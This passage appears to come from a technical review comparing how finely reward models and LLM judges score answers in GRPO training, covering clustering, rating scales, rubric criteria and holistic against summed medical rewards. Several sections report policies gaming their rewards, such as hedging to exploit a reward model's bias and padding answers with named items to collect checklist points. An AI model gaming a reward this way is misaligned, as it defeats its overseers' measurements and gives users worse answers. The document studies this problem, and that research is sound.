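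The benchmark's own score fell for all four models. Viswanathan and colleagues object that this score tolerates too much oversensitivity, which is a fair criticism of the margin. But most of the fall came from accuracy, which dropped from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1. On about a quarter of the prompts, clustering left at least one correct answer tied with a wrong one.

Two simpler methods also show why placement matters. Splitting each group at its median score reduced Skywork V1's discriminative ability to 67.6%, because the right answers rarely make up exactly half of a group. Averaging the four dropout scores left specificity at 42.2%, because averaging removes random variation but not a bias that is present in every run.

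### Training with and without clusters

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a policy learns a reward model's irrelevant preferences by training reward models to favor hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained the reward models on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, only one answer followed the instructions. In the other 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each reward three times.

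With 20% hedging pairs and the raw reward, the policy's accuracy rose at first, then fell as it hedged more. One prompt was a riddle whose answer was a casino. After 112 steps on the raw reward, the policy wrote "You could be a Casino possibly" and hedged further in the sentences that followed. With clustering, it hedged less and gave the same answer at steps 64 and 112. With 10% hedging pairs, the raw reward did less damage, but accuracy still declined. Clipping the most extreme 20% of rewards worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

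The second experiment used the four real reward models to train the same Llama model with GRPO. Half of the 60,000 prompts were ordinary chat requests and half were mathematics and instruction-following tasks, and the model generated eight answers to each prompt. The researchers tried a weak and a strong drift penalty, with three runs per setting. They tested the trained models on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Each table cell gives the average score with raw rewards, then with clustering.

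| Test, penalty | Before training | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, weak | 77.3 | 77.0 → 84.4 | 56.6 → 83.3 | 68.5 → 76.2 | 3.6 → 2.2 |
| MATH, weak | 47.2 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 39.5 → 45.9 | 19.1 → 38.0 |
| IFEval, weak | 77.5 | 52.6 → 55.8 | 77.9 → 79.1 | 43.5 → 63.0 | 53.0 → 77.8 |
| GSM8K, strong | 77.3 | 86.6 → 86.2 | 84.3 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 80.1 | 15.5 → 32.2 |
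| MATH, strong | 47.2 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 51.6 → 33.4 | 48.5 → 49.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |
| IFEval, strong | 77.5 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 81.8 → 82.5 | 66.1 → 69.1 | 60.0 → 80.0 |

Clustering gave the higher average in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 gains larger than one standard deviation and no significant losses. But one standard deviation is a weak test with three runs, and a run that collapses makes the standard deviation so large that a loss no longer counts as significant. Skywork V2 fell from 51.6 to 33.4 on MATH because one clustered run produced answers to the wrong question. Some raw runs also collapsed, which accounts for part of clustering's apparent gains.

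Clustering mostly reduced the harm from training on raw rewards. The trained policy beat the untrained one in 10 of the 24 settings with raw rewards and in 13 with clustering. Clustering helped most with GRM and ArmoRM, whose raw rewards did the most harm. For Skywork V1, strengthening the drift penalty raised the IFEval score with raw rewards from 52.6 to 76.3, while clustering under the weak penalty raised it by only 3.2 points. A developer with a good reward model may therefore gain more from adjusting the penalty than from clustering.

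### How well the premises hold

The idea that quality comes in a few levels suits factual questions, such as naming a champion or a color of the rainbow, where every correct answer is equally good. It suits essays and advice less well. Suppose three essays are worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and readers notice only differences of half a point or more. They can't tell the 7.4 essay from either of the others, but they prefer the 7.8 essay to the 7.0 one, so the essays can't be grouped into levels of equal quality. If training ignored every unnoticeable difference, a policy that could improve only in small steps would never be rewarded for improving.

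People may also disagree about which answers are equal. A reader who follows only singles tennis might find Djokovic a more useful answer than Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context, interpretation or bias. That is reasonable for this prompt but would be harder to defend for a question about style.

The rule that errors stay below half a level fails even in the Wimbledon example, where both reward models put a champion below a wrong answer. It is closer to true on the Ties prompts, where discriminative ability is between 93% and 99%, but harder comparisons probably break it more often. In Landesberg's benchmark, GPT-5 was right on only about two-thirds of the pairs it separated. If errors were normal and there were two levels of quality, two-thirds accuracy from raw scores would mean the gap between levels was smaller than the standard deviation of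 the errors. A threshold would then put fewer than half of the unequal pairs in the right order.

The hedging experiment supports the claim that errors are easier to learn than quality, but only for a preference that the researchers chose because it seemed easy to exploit. A better reason to expect trouble is that, as a policy improves, more of its answers reach the top level, until the only score differences left are grading errors. GRPO gives those differences full weight because it divides by the standard deviation. This would be a problem even if errors were no easier to learn than quality. In the hedging experiment, accuracy rose before it fell, which fits this explanation.

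Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it makes one choice and either of two equally good answers will do. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found that Ties scores predicted best-of-16 results less well than the benchmark's average did. They suggest that the downstream tests don't cover the skill that Ties measures. Another reason may be that a single arbitrary choice between equally good answers does no harm.

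### Prompted judges and weighted scores

Judges that score in whole numbers are less prone to oversensitivity than learned reward models because they already tie many pairs, though not necessarily the right ones. Malik and colleagues found that prompted judges and learned models scored in much the same range on the Ties prompts. Claude Opus 4 got 83.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2%, while two Skywork V2 models of different sizes got 81.2% and 67.4%. These scores combine accuracy and margin, so they don't measure specificity alone.

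Probability-weighted scores are more like those of a learned reward model, because they rarely tie and can pass on small biases that whole-number ratings hide. So they are probably oversensitive in the same way, though Viswanathan and colleagues didn't test this.

Clustering could work on weighted scores too. Most developers can't apply dropout to a judge that another company hosts, but they could set Δ from how much its scores change when they reword an answer. If rewording an answer moves its score by 0.8 points, there is little reason to reward a difference of 0.3 between two answers.

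### Ties from rounding and ties from clustering

Rounding to a short scale also creates ties, but its boundaries are fixed, so it can still separate equally good answers. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores for several such answers are spread evenly over one point. If they run from 7.5 to 8.5, rounding to whole numbers gives them all an 8. If they run from 7 to 8, the boundary at 7.5 puts half at 7 and half at 8, so half of all pairs get different scores. Averaged over all boundary positions, rounding separates a third of the pairs.

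Clustering puts its boundaries in the gaps between scores. The table shows both methods applied to six answers, with a Δ of 0.5 and scores that hardly vary between runs.

| Score | Rounded | Advantage after rounding | Cluster rank | Advantage after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.45 | 8 | +1 | 3 | +1.73 |
| 7.60 | 8 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7.55 | 8 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7.45 | 7 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7.40 | 7 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
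| 6.55 | 7 | −1 | 1 | −1.73 |

Rounding ties the best answer with one 0.85 points below it and separates two answers that are 0.1 apart. Clustering avoids both mistakes, but only if it receives the unrounded scores, because a judge's six whole numbers don't show which answers were close to a rounding boundary.

The advantage depends on scores forming clear bunches. If eight scores run from 7.0 to 8.4 in steps of 0.2, the gaps are all equal, so any division into clusters is as arbitrary as rounding. Clusters also depend on which other answers are in the group. With the same Δ, scores of 7.4 and 7.8 tie in a group whose only other score is 8.9, but not in a group that also contains 7.1 and 7.9, because each is then clustered with a closer score.

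## Whether finer scores train better models

Breaking ties is worth the trouble in training only if it produces a better policy. The case for expecting this rests on four premises:

1. GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards in a response group.
2. Coarse scores erase some of these differences.
3. The erased differences are real, so one of two tied answers is usually better.
4. A finer score restores the differences in the right order.

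The first two follow almost directly from arithmetic. The other two depend on the judge and the answers, and the evidence from fixed sets of answers is mixed. GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers it had tied, but longer scales broke ties little better than chance. Training runs show whether the policy benefits from the extra detail.

### True/false verdicts against ratings from 0 to 10

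Zhang and colleagues trained policies with two versions of a judge prompt. In one, the judge marks each criterion true or false, while in the other it rates how well the answer meets the criterion from 0 to 10. Everything else stays the same. The reward in both versions is a weighted sum over the question's criteria, so the experiment tests finer scores on separate criteria, not finer holistic scores.

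Summing scores across criteria already gives more levels than a holistic rating usually does. With seven equally weighted criteria, true/false verdicts allow 8 different rewards and 0–10 ratings allow 71. A holistic 1–10 judge has ten values available and uses fewer, so it could gain more from a finer scale, but its extra levels may also be less reliable.

The policies were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. Each trained with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5 3B, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B, on medical or scientific questions with eight answers per question. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on held-out questions from the training datasets. It also graded the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. Each cell gives the score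 out of 100 with true/false verdicts, then with 0–10 ratings.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | Held-out medicine | ResearchQA | Held-out science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | weaker | 14.0 → 13.9 | 26.6 → 25.5 | 37.1 → 40.0 | 30.2 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | weaker | 26.0 → 25.2 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 51.6 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | stronger | 15.8 → 16.4 | 28.0 → 28.5 | 38.3 → 40.2 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
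| Qwen3 1.7B | stronger | 26.1 → 26.9 | 32.1 → 32.6 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 52.2 → 52.0 |

The 0–10 ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven. With the stronger judge, they also produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. With the weaker judge, they did so in only three of eight, and the average gain of about a third of a point came entirely from the two science tests of one policy.

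Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Only five of the sixteen are larger than the standard deviations of both versions, and four of those five favour the 0–10 ratings. Coin flips would give the 0–10 ratings at least ten wins out of sixteen about 23% of the time. The 0–10 ratings won seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, and coin flips would give them at least seven only about 3.5% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each trained policy takes two tests, so the eight with the stronger judge come from only four pairs of policies.

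The choice of grader may also have helped, because GPT-OSS-120B belongs to the same family as the stronger judge. A policy that learned that judge's preferences more precisely might therefore score higher with the grader. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size from the Qwen2.5 family. The 0–10 ratings gave better results on three of four tests, with differences between −1.0 and +2.4 points, but these figures compare the best scores from any checkpoint and have no margins of error.

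The results fit the idea that a finer scale helps when the judge can order the newly separated answers correctly. Both judges gave fewer ties, but only the stronger one reliably trained better policies. But Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of judgment quality don't confirm this explanation. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of three larger models and found the opposite of what the training results would suggest. With 0–10 ratings, the stronger judge's agreement with the larger models fell in all four settings, while the weaker judge's rose in three of four.

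The two agreement figures are measured differently, which may explain the puzzle. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, but a rating earns partial credit, so a 7 where the reference is a 9 counts as 80% agreement. The same rule makes ratings look more repeatable. Suppose a judge grades an answer five times and one result differs. If that result is a flipped true/false verdict, 60% of the pairs of verdicts agree. If it is a 6 among four 7s, the average agreement is 96%. Neither figure measures whether the judge ranks eight answers to one question correctly, which is what GRPO depends on.

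### When ties rise and training doesn't suffer

Zhang and colleagues changed other parts of the judge's task, and some of these changes raised the tie rate as a side effect. In every case the judge gave true/false verdicts. The table shows one setting for each change and compares it with a judge that writes a critique and then a verdict on one criterion at a time. The tie figures come from the first 80 training steps of one run, while the test scores are averages over several runs.

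| Change | Setting | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | Qwen3 1.7B, stronger judge, medicine | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 26.1 → 26.2 and 32.1 → 32.3 |
| Critique after the verdict | Qwen2.5 1.5B, weaker judge, medicine | 36.3% → 43.7% | 7.3% → 12.6% | 14.0 → 15.3 and 26.6 → 27.5 |
| All criteria in one call | Qwen3 1.7B, weaker judge, science | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 55.8 → 54.7 and 51.6 → 49.4 |

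Without a critique, the judge tied twice as many pairs and gave every answer the same score in nearly two-fifths of groups, yet the policy did just as well on both tests. The lost score differences evidently mattered little in this setting. They may have been mostly noise, or the policy may have learned all it could from this judge using the remaining groups.

Moving the critique after the verdict is stronger evidence because its effects were consistent across settings. With the weaker judge, it raised the tie rate in all four settings and improved the test score in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it when choosing its verdict. If so, some of the extra score differences between answers came from the judge's mistakes, and removing them helped the policy.

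Grading all the criteria in one call produced more ties and lower test scores, as we would expect if finer scores train better models. But the verdicts also got worse. Agreement with the three larger models fell in seven of eight settings, and the weaker judge became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those early in the list. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in test scores came from ties and how much from worse judgment.

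These results are less surprising than they look, because a tie often does less harm than a false difference in scores. A tie wastes computation, while a false difference can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### The same ten-point scale with more information

Changing the information given to the judge had a much larger effect than changing its rating scale. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In every run in the table, the judge gave one overall rating from 1 to 10.

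| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best version beats the bare rating by 12 points, about eleven times the average gain from 0–10 verdicts with Zhang and colleagues' stronger judge. Nominal scale length can't explain any of this gap, because every row uses the same scale. Much of the gain probably comes from giving the judge more information. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and criteria written without one added 8.1. These gains overlap, since criteria written from a reference answer added 12.0 points, less than the two gains' sum of 15.9.

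Effective resolution could still explain part of the gap. A judge given a list of criteria may use more of the scale, but Gunjal and colleagues don't report tie rates. In a separate test on about 3,000 pairs of answers, the criteria made judges of every size more likely to rate the better answer higher, and helped the smaller judges most. That test counts a tie as a failure, so the criteria may have broken ties, corrected wrong orders, or both.

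The 12-point difference is less certain than it looks. HealthBench grades answers against lists of criteria, which gives an advantage to a policy trained on such lists. In a separate set of runs, the relative gain over the bare rating was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where this advantage doesn't apply, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The table also gives no margins of error. What appears to be the last row's setup scored 37.2% in another set of runs, so a difference of about a point means little.

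A better judge only partly made up for missing criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the size of the judge, policies trained on ratings without criteria scored between 22.0% and 25.4%, and policies trained with criteria scored between 25.0% and 27.9%.

### One rating against a sum of thirty verdicts

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, for medical questions, one rating from 1 to 10 trained a better policy than a sum of about thirty verdicts, which suggests that resolution is not what matters most. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and three runs for each reward. They kept the training questions fixed and changed how the judge turned the criteria for each question into a reward.

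The evaluation measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the share of HealthBench's question-specific criteria that an answer meets, weighted by importance. *Appropriateness* uses a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, graded both. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

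The table lists the rewards roughly from coarse to fine. The number of values is the maximum the verdicts allow, ignoring a small penalty that every version applied to very long answers.

| Reward | Possible values | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| One yes/no verdict on the whole answer | 2 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
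| One 1–10 rating with the criteria in view | 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Yes/no verdicts on two to five groups of criteria | up to 32 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum of yes/no verdicts on every criterion | about 30 or more | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Ratings from 0 to 3 on the same groups of criteria | up to 1,024 | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

The holistic rating beat the sum by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, its lead on appropriateness was 18.1 points (47.6 against 29.5). But there is no general trend in favour of coarse rewards, since four of the five trained policies have almost the same appropriateness even though their rewards range from 2 possible values to 1,024.

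The single yes/no verdict gave every answer the same score in 63–66% of the groups, so only about 22 of the 64 prompts in each training step gave the policy anything to learn from the reward. The policy still matched the others on appropriateness and lost about 1.5 points of coverage, only slightly more than the variation between runs. This isn't a clean test of resolution, because the grading prompt was also worded differently. A model had rewritten the whole checklist as one description.

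The comparison between yes/no verdicts and 0–3 ratings on groups of criteria is cleaner, because both use the same descriptions. The finer version scored 0.5 points lower on appropriateness and 0.1 higher on coverage, both within the variation between runs. A second grader, Doubao-lite, scored the finer version 2.8 points higher on appropriateness and 3.3 higher on coverage. But Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training judge and tended to score longer answers higher, and the finer version's answers were 17% longer. Zhang and colleagues' grader also shared a family with their stronger judge, so their gains from 0–10 ratings may partly reflect the same effect.

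### Why the sum did worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the summed score's failure to the way points gained on some criteria can offset points lost on others. If thirty criteria have equal weight, each is worth 3.3 points out of 100, whether it covers the correct decision about an emergency or a reminder to drink water. A policy that often gets the decision wrong can make up the points by adding details that satisfy easy criteria.

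Grouping changes what each addition is worth. If a group counts only when all its criteria hold, and the criteria are met independently, then:

value of meeting one criterion = (the group's share of the reward) × (the chance that the group's other criteria all hold)

Suppose the thirty criteria form five groups of six, and each group earns 20 points only if all six criteria are met. If the policy meets each of the other five criteria in a group half the time, meeting the sixth adds 20 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.6 points on average. If it meets each of them 80% of the time, meeting the sixth adds about 6.6 points. The policy therefore gains little from meeting scattered criteria and more from completing a group that is nearly finished.

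The holistic rating has no such formula, but its behaviour can be measured. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Sum of verdicts | One 1–10 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 |
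| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Naming an item raised the sum a lot but raised the holistic rating hardly more than a paraphrase did. The holistic rating also dropped when the answer recommended a needless test, which no criterion in the sum prohibited. The coarser score was more accurate here because the judge could consider the whole answer.

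Removing the key recommendation barely changed either reward. The holistic rating fell by 1.2 points, as it would if about one answer in eight or nine lost a single point on the ten-point scale. The third premise therefore holds in this case, because a holistic rating mostly erases a real and important difference. But the finer reward didn't recover that difference, since the sum fell by even less.

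A rating's upper limit may also help. Once an answer has earned a 10, another paragraph can't raise its score, whereas a sum can keep rising until the answer meets the last criterion. Score compression near the top hides differences between good answers, but it may also remove some of the reward for padding. The effect on length was small in this experiment, where the holistic rating still produced answers of 10,700 characters, 9% shorter than the sum's. Length doesn't seem to be the main problem, since halving the response limit for the sum made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1.

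The holistic rating's advantage also depends on the subject. It beat the sum by 5.1 to 5.9 points in three dialogue runs, on a similar measure of appropriateness, but by only 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 points in science. The science questions have about seven criteria each, and many require a derivation that a policy can't fake by naming a term, so summing the verdicts gives the policy fewer undeserved points.

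None of the medical rewards in the table improved appropriateness over the untrained model, which scored 54.1 with short, cautious answers that missed most of the question-specific criteria. The holistic rating still lowered appropriateness, but by less. These results therefore show only that a finer reward can do worse than a coarse one if it scores the wrong things, not that coarse scores are good for training.

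### The experiment that would settle it

No training run described so far changes only the resolution of a holistic reward, and none trains a policy on probability-weighted scores. The tests of weighted scores all used fixed sets of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains.

The closest available evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found a modest gain from finer verdicts when the judge was good, while Viswanathan and colleagues usually got better results by making the scores of learned reward models coarser.

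A direct test would be easy to set up, because one judge call can supply two rewards. One policy would train on the most probable rating and another on the probability-weighted score, with the same judge, prompt and number of calls. A third policy could train on the most probable rating plus a small random decimal, which breaks as many ties as the weighted score but adds no information about quality.

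The test would need more runs than most of these studies used. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the typical standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.6 points. With that much variation, a developer would need six or seven runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. The final grader should come from a different model family than the judge, given how much the choice of grader changed the verdict on the 0–3 ratings. If training on the weighted score beat training on the most probable rating, but training on the random decimals didn't, the gain would have to come from real differences that were lost in whole-number ratings.
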